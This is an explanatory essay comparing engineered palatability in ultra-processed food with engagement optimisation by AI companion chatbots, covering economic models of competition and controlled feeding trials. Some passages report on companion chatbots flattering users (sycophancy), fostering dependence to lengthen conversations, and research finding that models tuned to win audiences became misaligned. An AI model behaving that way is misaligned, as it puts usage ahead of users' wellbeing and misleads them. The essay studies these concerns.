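# What engineered palatability in food shows about competition among AI companions

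## Engineered palatability and AI companions: what is being compared

Engineered palatability is the design of a food's composition, texture and flavour so that people like it more or eat more of it. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Critics compare the two because the makers of both earn more when customers come back, can measure whether they do, and can change the product accordingly, while the customer may end up no better off. Concern about food goes back decades, and governments have responded with taxes, labels and limits on ingredients. Concern about companions is a few years old, and lawmakers have only begun to respond.

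### The food vocabulary

Nutrition researchers use several overlapping terms for the foods at issue, and studies and laws do not all use the same one. The best known is "ultra-processed food", which comes from NOVA, a classification proposed in 2010 by a team at the University of São Paulo. *Nova food classification system* (Louzada and Gabe, 2025) describes its four groups with examples. Corn can appear in all four. Corn on the cob belongs to group 1, fresh or minimally processed food. Starch extracted from corn belongs to group 2, processed culinary ingredients, along with oil, sugar, butter and salt. Corn canned in brine belongs to group 3, processed food, because it combines a group 1 food with a group 2 ingredient. An extruded corn breakfast cereal belongs to group 4, ultra-processed food.

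Group 4 consists of industrial formulations made largely from extracted ingredients and additives, with little of the original food left. In practice, a product belongs in the group if its ingredients list includes even one substance that home cooks hardly ever use, such as maltodextrin or soy protein isolate, or one "cosmetic" additive, such as a flavouring or colour. The group includes soft drinks and sausages, but also infant formula and plant-based meat substitutes. Group 4 products supply almost 20% of calories in Brazil and more than half in the United States.

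"Hyper-palatable food" is a category based on nutrients. Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025), in *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, apply a definition under which a food qualifies if it passes any one of these thresholds:

- fat and salt: more than 25% of calories from fat, and sodium at 0.30% or more of weight;
- fat and sugar: more than 20% of calories from fat and more than 20% from sugar;
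- carbohydrate and salt: more than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, and sodium at 0.20% or more of weight.

The definition does not depend on processing, so a home-cooked dish can qualify. It excludes drinks, so a cola does not qualify even though it is ultra-processed. Jun and colleagues found that, among 314,229 products from 17 countries, the share meeting both this definition and the one for ultra-processed food ranged from 33% in Bulgaria to 50% in the United States. These percentages count products in a database, most of them packaged, and do not measure how much of each people eat.

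Energy density, a simpler measure, is the number of calories per gram, which fat raises and water lowers. A 200-gram bowl of soup with 100 calories has an energy density of 0.5, while a 50-gram snack bar with 250 calories has an energy density of 5.

The bliss point is the level of an ingredient or trait at which liking peaks. Adding sugar to a pudding makes people like it more up to that point and less beyond it, so a graph of liking against sugar is an upside-down U. Food companies have long used such curves to choose recipes. Spinelli, Prescott and colleagues (2021), in *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability*, gave 1,208 Italian adults chocolate pudding with 38, 83, 119 and 233 grams of sugar per kilogram. Of those the researchers could classify, about a fifth showed this curve, with a peak between 83 and 119 grams. For another two-fifths, liking rose up to 119 grams and then levelled off. The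 rest preferred each sweeter version to the last, and their peak may lie beyond the range tested. In *Relationship between Sucrose Taste Detection Thresholds and Preferences*, adults also chose less sugar than children and adolescents did. A company with one recipe therefore has to decide which customers to please, while a company whose chatbot adapts to each user largely avoids that choice.

Ludwig (2026) argues in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* that the term "hyper-palatable" is circular, because researchers pick out foods by nutrient combinations that go with overeating, then explain the overeating by a palatability that nobody has measured. Many common binge foods, such as bread and popcorn, are rather bland. Many ultra-processed products date from the low-fat era and have a lower energy density than their full-fat counterparts. Ludwig suspects that fast-digesting carbohydrate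 causes the overeating instead, and cites a blinded trial of two meals matched for calories, nutrients and sweetness. Four hours after the faster-digesting meal, participants were hungrier and had more activity in a brain region linked to craving.

The objection applies more to the name than to the thresholds. Anyone with a nutrition label can check whether a food meets them, and a researcher can then test separately whether people eat more of it. But meeting them is not evidence about taste. Research on companions can have the same problem. If "engaging" only means "heavily used", calling a chatbot engaging doesn't explain why people use it heavily. To explain that, researchers have to name a feature, vary it, and see whether use changes.

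### Liking and wanting

People can eat a lot of something they do not especially enjoy. Robinson and Berridge, who explain this by distinguishing wanting from liking, describe the origins of that distinction in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Experiments on rats contradicted the view, held by most neuroscientists in the 1980s, that dopamine is the brain's pleasure signal. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, which gives researchers a measure of pleasure that does not depend on how much the animal eats. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without showing any more pleasure in it.

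Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed a theory of addiction based on this difference, in which repeated drug use can sensitise the wanting system in vulnerable people, so that wanting grows while liking stays level or fades. Studies of people have since supported the theory. In one, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder over ten years reported wanting alcohol increasingly, while their liking for it stayed at the same high level. In another, cocaine users kept choosing a dose so weak that they insisted it was a placebo.

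The theory originally concerned drugs, but its authors now extend it, based on brain-imaging studies, to some people who gamble compulsively or binge on food. They do not extend it to everyone who indulges, since by their figures only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Jun and colleagues argue that hyper-palatable foods work through wanting rather than liking. This answers part of Ludwig's complaint, but it makes "palatable" an odd word for these foods, because the word refers to liking.

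None of this work involved chatbots, and heavy use of an app does not by itself show that anyone wants it more than they like it. The distinction between wanting and liking is still useful. Benefit, meaning what a product does for the user's health, wellbeing or considered goals, is separate from both. High ratings are the closest sign of liking and return visits the closest sign of wanting, but a company can collect plenty of both without learning anything about benefit.

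### AI companions and how they earn money

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, makes the usual distinction between a general assistant, whose session ends once it answers a question, and a companion, which has a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, find that companion apps such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI share three features: they express empathy, have human traits such as names and backstories, and adapt to the user, often by remembering past conversations.

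Many people use a general assistant for company instead. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports on a survey of the United States and Britain by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli, in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Far fewer felt an emotional bond with an AI system. The rate was under 10% among those aged 25 to 34, and no other age group had a higher rate.

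Makers of the big assistants told Axios that people rarely use them for company. But ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). If one in a hundred used it for company, that would be ten million people, close to the whole user base of Character.AI. The time Americans spend on assistants is also growing faster. In 2025 it rose 411%, compared with 40% for companion apps, according to EMARKETER.

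The dedicated apps are a crowded and fairly small business. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) cites a count of 337 apps with revenue, which took in $82 million in the first half of 2025, with the top tenth earning 89% of the money. Muldoon and Parke cite a market forecast of about $141 billion by 2030, more than a thousand times the $120 million that Gadget Review expected for 2025. Either the two figures measure very different things or the forecast is unrealistic.

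AI companion companies make money in three main ways. MiniMax, the Chinese maker of the companion app Talkie, lists all three in its Hong Kong share-listing document: subscriptions for premium features, virtual items that users buy with credits, and advertisements that earn money when someone views or clicks them. MiniMax averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and had about 1.8 million paying users, but these figures include its video generator and other products.

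ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang shows how much a small, devoted user base can be worth. Users pay 25 yuan a month, or buy a virtual currency called "cat food" at one yuan per hundred units. According to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), the app has had one to two million monthly users for most of its life. But in the first quarter of 2026 it earned more than any other generative AI app on Apple devices in China, including ByteDance's assistant Doubao, which has over 200 million daily users. Maoxiang has earned only about $22 million from Apple users since March 2024.

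Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps in the West, went bankrupt with about 12 million users. Huxiu puts its peak subscription income at $2.8 million, against monthly computing bills that once reached $10 million. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly ad sales grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months and that computing made up 45% of costs.

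Unlike an extra sale of food, an extra message under a flat subscription costs the maker computing power without bringing in more income. The heaviest users are the most expensive to serve, and the company recovers that cost only if they stay subscribed. Advertising and virtual items tie income more directly to time spent. Muldoon and Parke report an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest, which put subscription income at about three cents per hour of use and thought that advertising on the social media model could multiply it by five. The incentive to lengthen conversations therefore depends on how a company makes its money, and Character.AI was moving towards the model where that incentive is strongest.

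In the industry, engagement means measured use: session length, messages sent, return visits and retention (the share of users who stay). Companies can raise it using A/B tests and reward models. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. A reward model is a second AI model that learns from people's ratings or behaviour to score a chatbot's replies. Developers then train the chatbot to get higher scores. Engagement optimization means choosing or training a product to increase measured use, and some companion makers have practised it openly.

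Critics expect it to encourage relationship-seeking, chatbot behaviour that builds a bond with the user, such as simulated emotion and self-disclosure. They also expect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests support. But sycophancy need not be deliberate. Nomi's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, told Axios that it remains the hardest problem in companion AI.

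### Who makes the comparison

Some users make this comparison unprompted. *Social Snacks*, an essay from the research institute Data & Society, draws on the institute's interviews with people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. One participant, called Ariel, said that "junk food can be manufactured to make you want it more" and thought the same could be true of ChatGPT. Another, Trevor, joked that his $20 ChatGPT subscription bought him a "diet girlfriend".

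Ariel was talking about manufactured craving, while Trevor meant a lighter substitute for something he could not get, which he did not mistake for the original. The essay adds a third idea, that companions give comfort in the moment but lack the "social nutrition" that sustains people. Interviews are good evidence of how users see a product but not of how its maker built it. Data & Society also concedes that for many users the alternative is isolation rather than a thriving social life, so the comfort a companion gives may matter more to them than to people with other company.

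Muldoon and Parke do not mention food, but they supply the economic half of the argument. In what they call the "engagement-wellbeing paradox", a developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve, because a more dependent user brings in more revenue and data. They see three ways this can happen. Constant affirmation makes leaving harder, the company can change the companion at will while only the user can be hurt, and time with the app can displace the practice that human relationships need.

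Their work is cultural and economic theory, and it relies on examples rather than measurements. They accept that user and company interests overlap up to a point, and that not every user is affected. They exclude general assistants, arguing that the financial incentives differ. But Ariel and Trevor were talking about ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, so the food comparison and the economic argument do not yet describe the same product.

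### The comparison as a chain of claims

Together, these arguments amount to five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and the comparison could hold for only some of them.

1. Makers can tune a product for use. They can find out which features raise eating or chatting, and change them on purpose.
2. People use tuned products more. Showing this takes a comparison with an untuned version, preferably with random assignment, since lonely people may seek out companions in the first place.
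3. The extra use brings no matching benefit. It may even carry what economists call an internality, a cost that people impose on their own later selves and do not weigh when they choose. Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika companion her husband, disputes that users choose blindly: "We're lonely, not stupid," she told Axios.
4. Competition rewards the tuning, so that a maker who holds back loses customers to one who does not. The claim fails if users tire of flattery, or if heavy users cost more than they bring in.
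5. Policy can change what companies sell. It can do so through reformulation, which means changing the make-up of an existing product, whether by a new recipe or by a change to a model's training or instructions. Substitution can undo the gain, if people switch to another product when a government taxes, limits or changes the first.

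## Economic models of competition for consumption

The fourth of the five claims, that competition rewards tuning, is partly about incentives, so economists can study it with models before much data exists. A model can show what would have to be true of users and companies for competition to harm or help, but it cannot show how a real company behaves. Most of the models here were written for social media or AI advice, so it is unclear how well they fit food or companions.

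### Chips, salad and session length

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill. The host can't tell these cases apart by looking at how much the guest ate.

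The model gives each user of an online platform two selves. The reflective self knows roughly how much it wants, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. The impulsive self takes the next item if the last one appealed to it. As the user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, four quantities determine what happens:

- *v*, the value per item: what the reflective self gains on average from each item while it is still interested.
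- *W*, the outside option: what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- *q*, the span: the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness: the chance, after each item, that impulse decides and the user carries on without considering whether to stop.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user cannot leave until impulse lets go. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which is worth nothing and costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

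length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5. The table compares two changes that a platform might make to its content.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | −1.5 |
| Longer span | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Both changes make sessions much longer, so an A/B test on session length would count both as successes. But the longer span doubles what users gain, while the extra moreishness leaves them worse off than if they had never visited, and a platform cannot distinguish the two from usage data alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users as well off as possible. Its only mistake is treating what people do as evidence of what they want.

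The −1.5 in the table can occur only if the user does not anticipate it. In the paper, users can estimate what a visit will be worth, and they stay away if the value is negative. If a platform kept raising p in this example, the average session would lengthen from 5 items to 7.5 at a p of about 0.71, and beyond that the user would quit altogether, or go "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

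*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that many companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose a large share of their users in the long run. This pattern could fit the model, but it is weak evidence because boredom, the price or a new relationship could also explain why people leave.

Moreishness can also come with value. Suppose v = 1.5 + p and q stays at 0.8. Net utility then rises with p from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0 at p = 0.55, before falling to zero at a p of about 0.87, where sessions are longest at nearly 12 items. Compared with that peak, a rule against anything moreish would reduce this user's net utility by 1.5, and a platform that maximised engagement would reduce it by the whole 4.0.

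Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when users are not acting on impulse, if content is divided into more items that are each worth less. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that spread a single answer over ten messages would have the same effect.

A platform can learn more from other kinds of data. It can ask users how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they did (5 items against 9 in the moreish case above). It can suggest a break and see how many people leave, since those who still want more will carry on. It can count visitors as well as minutes, because longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest junk food. However, surveys produce far less data than usage logs. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a restaurant at least knows the nutritional content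 of its dishes, while a platform typically has no direct measure of how well off it leaves people.

### Two companies competing for the same hours

Kleinberg and colleagues model one platform, so their result does not depend on competition. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) add competing platforms. Each company offers a free service, earns more when it gets more attention, and chooses how addictive to make the service, *d*. Raising *d* makes the service less worth joining but makes each extra minute on it more rewarding for those who have joined. They have in mind features such as infinite scrolling and loot boxes (randomised prizes in video games). The user sees every company's *d*, decides which services to join, and then divides up to *A* hours among them.

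Competition has two opposing effects on d, the addictiveness of a service. Users with alternatives lose less by refusing a bad service, which pushes companies to lower d. But companies can also win hours that users spend with rivals, which pushes them to raise d. Ichihashi and Kim call the second effect business stealing.

The second effect is easiest to see with one of the forms of utility they use, v(a − d). Here *a* is the time spent on a service, and v now stands for a function that rises more and more slowly. One way to read d is as a habit: the higher it is, the more time a user needs for the same satisfaction. Suppose that someone has joined two services and has a fixed A hours to divide between them. They will move time towards whichever service offers more for the next minute until the two are equal. With this function, that happens when a1 − d1 = a2 − d2. Since a1 + a2 = A, it follows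 that:

a1 = A/2 + (d1 − d2)/2

Suppose A is 4 hours and both companies start with d at zero, so each gets 2 hours. If the first raises d to 1, it gets 2.5 hours and its rival gets 1.5. If the rival then does the same, both are back at 2 hours, but the user now gets only as much from those 2 hours on each service as they used to get from one. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) has a related example, in which Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive when its competitors' content does.

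The user's freedom not to join limits d. A user gets 2·v(A/2 − d) from using both services and would get v(A − d) from using only one. Companies raise d until these are equal. A company that raised d further would lose all of the user's time instead of gaining a little more.

The table gives the outcome for four kinds of market when v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), a function that Ichihashi and Kim use, and A is 2 hours. In two of the markets, companies charge a flat price to join and earn nothing from attention.

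| Market | d | Price per service | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, earning from attention | 0 | free | 0.86 |
| Two companies, earning from attention | 0.51 | free | 0.77 |
| Two companies, charging a flat price | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| One company, charging a flat price | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |

Among the free services, the user does better with a monopoly, even though a second service would be worth having if both competitors kept d at zero, which would give the user a payoff of 1.26. The monopolist has no reason to raise d because it already gets both hours. This result assumes that the monopolist chooses the least addictive of several equally profitable designs, and Ichihashi and Kim acknowledge that it fails if the monopolist chooses the most addictive. They show that the assumption is unnecessary if making a service more addictive costs money.

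The result reverses when users have time to spare. Suppose the user gives up other things worth 0.5 for each hour online and can spend at most 1 hour there. If d were zero, the user would give a monopolist only 0.69 hours. The monopolist therefore raises d to 0.31, where the user spends the full hour and gains nothing overall. Two competitors would settle on a d of about 0.16, leaving the user a gain of 0.07. Competition therefore does harm when companies can only take time from each other, but does good when a monopolist could take it from the rest of the user's life. Ichihashi and Kim have no general result for cases in between.

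In the model, harm is more likely when there are many services, which makes time scarcer, or when making a service addictive is costly. If that cost is high enough, competition raises addictiveness, d, however much time users have, and the companies would earn more if all had to respect a cap on it. Companion makers that privately regret an arms race might then accept a common rule that none would adopt alone.

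### Flat prices and time limits

In the table, the user is worse off paying flat fees than using two free, addictive services, even though a company that earns a flat fee gains nothing from attention and so sets d to zero. This is because a user who drops one service can spend the saved time on the other, and that extra time is more rewarding when services are addictive. Addictive services therefore make the user's threat to leave stronger, so companies have to offer the user more. Ichihashi and Kim prove this for any market with at least two companies and a fixed total of attention.

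So a switch from advertising to subscriptions could make companions less addictive without making their users better off. In the model, users also pay only once, when they join. Real subscriptions come up for renewal, and if attachment makes people renew, companies that charge a flat fee still have an incentive to create it.

Time limits have mixed effects too. In the example with free services, a law that cut the user's total time from 2 hours to 1 would lower d from 0.51 to 0.17. It would also lower the user's payoff from 0.77 to 0.56, because they had a good use for the lost hour. Ichihashi and Kim find that, where companies compete, a suitable limit on total time helps users who were not already using all their available time, though it never brings d to zero. A limit on each service works better. With a cap of 1 hour per service, neither company could take time from the other, so d would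 fall to zero and the user would get the full payoff of 1.26. People who set limits for themselves do not get this benefit, because one person's limit does not change how a company designs its product.

### The case that competition protects users

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, they imagine a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Every sponsor wants patients to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. No single model is trustworthy, but each drug has only one manufacturer, so the models' biases point in different directions and cancel out when averaged. They prove that under this kind of condition, competition can give the doctor nearly all the benefit of a perfectly aligned model.

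In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the result to many users who want different things. They call their condition "weak market alignment", and it has two parts:

1. Each provider's payoff is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user.
2. Each user's utility is roughly a weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user, plus a constant, with no negative weights.

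Only some of the providers in the market have to meet the condition. If they do, and providers can tailor their models to each user, every user does almost as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that has the information those providers share. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no provider could gain by changing its own policy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some user does worse than this. Any of these providers could offer that user the ideal policy, and the user would switch to it. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by making this offer. But by the second part of the condition, a weighted sum of the providers' gains equals the user's gain, which is positive, so at least one provider must gain. If the condition holds only approximately, the user can fall short by an amount that depends on the size of the errors.

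Tailoring lets a provider treat each user separately. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two providers and two users, in which each provider would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, both may reveal nothing. If they can tailor their models, each user finds a provider willing to help. Personalisation therefore protects users in this theorem, although critics of companions usually see it as a way to exploit them.

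Collina and colleagues tested the condition with opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted mixes of models matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and the match improved as they added models. This is evidence that models express varied opinions, but it is weak evidence about whether their makers have varied commercial aims. Companions could fail the condition if those aims are too similar.

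If every companion maker cares only about minutes of use, any weighted sum of their aims also measures only minutes. No such sum can represent the interests of a user who benefits from half an hour a day but is harmed by four hours. The drug companies in the example, by contrast, wanted patients to recover. The condition is more plausible if some makers charge a flat subscription, which gives them a reason to prefer shorter conversations. Even then, the makers' aims must still track the user's benefit after their opposing biases cancel.

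The theorem also assumes that users pick the best provider for them, converse with it optimally and act on what they learn without error. It measures utility by the decisions people make afterwards, which works better for a doctor choosing a treatment than for a lonely person who wants the conversation itself.

The evidence on what competition does to chatbots is thin and mixed. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that optimising language models to win over customers, voters or social media audiences could make them misaligned, even when they were instructed to stay truthful. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages about economic decisions to 54 released models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this tendency did not increase significantly after 2024. Participants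 in their experiment also did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' bliss point.

El and Zou's result shows what training for approval can do, and Conlon and Schwardmann's shows that the leading companies have not obviously been racing in that direction. Neither result concerns companionship, where users may want more affirmation than they do from an adviser. If users have a bliss point for sycophancy, competition should push companies towards it but not past it. But the level that benefits users most might be lower.

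### Which assumptions fit food and companions

The two-selves model suits food well. Shoppers decide in the store whether to buy chips and at home when to stop eating them. Leaving the bag on the shelf is like not visiting the platform.

How well the model fits AI companions depends on their design. A video feed supplies the next item automatically, while a chatbot waits for the user to write something. In an extension of their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat having to choose the next item as a break in impulsive consumption, which autoplay avoids. By that reasoning, a companion that only answers should be less moreish than a feed. One that ends every reply with a question, or sends the first message, would be more moreish than one that only answers.

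Ichihashi and Kim's model fits food less well. Like platforms that sell attention, food companies earn more when people consume more, but they charge for each packet, so the customer also pays more. The assumption of a fixed total also fails for food. If people ate a fixed amount, a tastier snack would only take sales from other foods, but the worry about engineered palatability is that people eat more overall. That is closer to the case where users have time to spare. AI companions could fit either case, since they may take time mainly from games and videos or from sleep and friends. The effect of competition depends on which.

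Ichihashi and Kim also assume that people can join several services at once. They note that if users could join only one, competing companies would set d to zero, because the only way to win a user would be to offer the service most worth joining. Someone who wants a single, partner-like companion is in roughly this position when they first choose one. This protection may not last, because companies in the model fix d before anyone joins, while a companion maker can change its product after a user has built up months of shared history that they cannot take elsewhere.

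Refusing to join is also a weaker threat against a general assistant. People who rely on ChatGPT for work are unlikely to give it up even if its conversation becomes too absorbing.

Some features may not involve the trade-off. If a feature makes a companion both more worth joining and more rewarding to use, competition over it improves quality. Memory could be such a feature. But Ichihashi and Kim also interpret d as the amount of personal data a service requires, and memory could fit that interpretation too. Users would then give up some privacy when they join and get a service that rewards their time more afterwards.

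The most important assumption in both models is that users have foresight, because they protect themselves mainly by staying away. Ichihashi and Kim say their model suits people who know they are susceptible and may avoid a service for that reason. Sara Megan Kay in effect claims that companion users have this foresight when she says they are lonely but not stupid. Users without it will join a service whose d is too high, and a company can keep raising d without putting them off. In the chips model, they are the ones who return for sessions worth −1.5. The harm they fail to foresee is an internality, and its size is central to the formula economists use to set an optimal tax on sugary drinks.

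Some of these users will learn from experience and leave, which may partly explain the high turnover at companion apps. But learning is harder if using the product changes what people want later, an effect that Kleinberg and colleagues leave out. Someone who judged a companion correctly in the first week could still misjudge what it would be like after three months.

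## Controlled feeding trials

The economic models assume that makers can change a product so that people consume more of it. For food, the best test of that assumption is a trial in which researchers provide every meal, let people eat as much as they like and weigh the leftovers. Most of these trials use a crossover design, in which each participant eats two diets in random order, so researchers can compare how the same person responds to each. This avoids the main weakness of surveys, which is that people who choose a lot of ultra-processed food may differ from others in ways that also affect their weight.

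### The 2019 hospital trial

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of whether ultra-processed food makes people overeat. The researchers admitted ten men and ten women to a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. The participants were 31 years old on average and slightly overweight. They spent two weeks on a diet that drew 81% of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet that contained none, with no break between them.

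The researchers offered participants about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. They matched the meals on the two diets for calories, carbohydrate, fat, protein, sugar, salt, fibre and overall energy density. Participants still ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

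Part of the change in weight was probably water. A pound of body fat is usually taken to hold 3,500 calories, so 508 extra calories a day for two weeks would add about 0.9 kg of fat, half of the 1.8 kg gap in weight between the diets. Body scans showed a gap of about 0.7 kg in fat. Participants also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet, and those with the largest difference in salt tended to have the largest difference in weight. The evidence that people ate more is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much fat they gained.

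Participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. The average ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance, and ratings of familiarity, hunger, fullness and satisfaction were also similar. A trial of 20 people could miss a modest difference in liking, but these ratings would not have predicted the extra 508 calories a day that participants ate on the ultra-processed diet.

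Two physical differences were much clearer. Participants ate the ultra-processed meals about 7 grams a minute faster, and the solid food in those meals had 1.96 calories per gram, compared with 1.06 in the other meals. The overall energy density of the two menus matched only because Hall and colleagues made up for a lack of fibre in the ultra-processed menu with supplements dissolved in drinks. The drinks lowered the average but do little to fill people up.

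The excess shrank over time. Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, but in the final week of each diet the excess was still 459 calories a day.

Once a week, participants spent a day in a sealed chamber that measured how much energy they burned. Each diet had a separate menu for chamber days, and on those days participants ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the other). The chamber itself may have changed how they ate, or the chamber's ultra-processed meals may have lacked whatever caused the overeating on other days.

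### Energy density and hyper-palatable food

Hall later joined a team that reanalysed the 2019 data to see which items people had chosen from their trays. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,680 meals, excluding drinks and snacks. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight but took in about 330 fewer calories a day. More than half of that weight came from items with less than one calorie per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables. People given the more calorie-dense food ate less of it, but not enough to make up for the extra calories in each gram.

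The gap at meals was about 500 calories with drinks included, which implies that drinks supplied roughly a third of it. Some of those drinks were on the menu to carry the fibre supplements, so trying to match the diets on fibre may have widened the gap.

Brunstrom and colleagues also measured how evenly a meal's energy was split between carbohydrate and fat. If *x* is carbohydrate's share of the energy from the two, their index is:

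blend = 1 − |2x − 1|

The index measures how evenly a food's energy is split between fat and carbohydrate. A food with an equal split, roughly like a croissant, scores 1, and a food with 90% from carbohydrate scores 0.2. Earlier experiments had found that people find such mixtures more rewarding than foods with the same calories mostly from one source. Ultra-processed lunches scored 0.82 on average and unprocessed lunches 0.74, with a similar gap at dinner. Together, the index and the amount of low-density food in a meal predicted the meal's calories well, with a correlation of 0.78. But participants chose what to eat from each tray, so the correlation cannot show that either property caused them to eat more.

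The ultra-processed meals of 2019 had contained denser food and more hyper-palatable food, so Hall varied these two properties deliberately in his next trial. He designed three ultra-processed diets that differed in them, plus a minimally processed diet for comparison, and each participant ate each diet for one week. In *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, Hall gave interim results for the first 18 of 36 planned participants. The percentages in the table are shares of the calories in the meals served, and the last column is the difference in intake from the minimally processed diet.

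| Diet | Ultra-processed | Hyper-palatable | Calories per gram of solid food | Extra calories eaten per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, both properties low | 81% | 55% | 1.01 | about 170 |
| Ultra-processed, only energy density high | 80% | 56% | 1.90 | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, both properties high | 88% | 74% | 1.95 | about 1,000 |

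When the share of hyper-palatable food and the energy density were both high, people ate about 1,000 extra calories a day. Cutting the share of hyper-palatable food reduced this by about 200 calories, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Halving the energy density as well removed another 630. The remaining 170 calories were not significantly different from zero, and Hall told the magazine *Nutrition Action* that people did not overeat on this diet. With only 18 participants, however, the result is consistent with anything from no extra calories to more than 300 a day.

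Energy density looks like the more important of the two properties, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers nearly halved energy density but cut the share of calories from hyper-palatable food only from 74% to 56%. The trial also had no diet with low energy density and a lot of hyper-palatable food, so it cannot show whether such food leads to overeating when it is not energy-dense.

The low-density ultra-processed diet still contained dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. Hall concludes that additives are probably not very important for overeating, though he did not test them separately. Neither meal pleasantness nor eating rate differed significantly between the four diets.

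The trial ended in August 2025, and its registry entry, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, lists 66 participants. In IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, an interview for a food scientists' magazine, Hall said that he and his colleagues had analysed the main outcomes. He said people still overate on the diet with both properties high, and that lowering both prevented this, but he gave no final figures. In June 2026, *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) did not include the trial among the published trials it discussed. The numbers in the table are therefore still interim, but the broad conclusion rests on the completed trial.

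Protein may matter too. According to one theory, people eat until they have had enough protein, so they eat more when their diet contains slightly less of it. In the 2019 trial, participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, and the ultra-processed diet contained slightly less protein per calorie. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most half of the extra calories they ate on that diet. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* reports a trial in which 21 young adults ate two equally palatable ultra-processed diets for 54 hours each. They ate 196 fewer calories a day on the diet with 30% protein than on the diet with 13%. But they still took in 18% more energy than they burned, compared with 32% more on the lower-protein diet.

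Ludwig's alternative explanation, fast-digesting carbohydrate, does not easily fit the 2019 result, because Hall's team had matched the two diets on glycaemic load, a measure of how much the carbohydrate in food raises blood sugar.

### Soft food and fast eating

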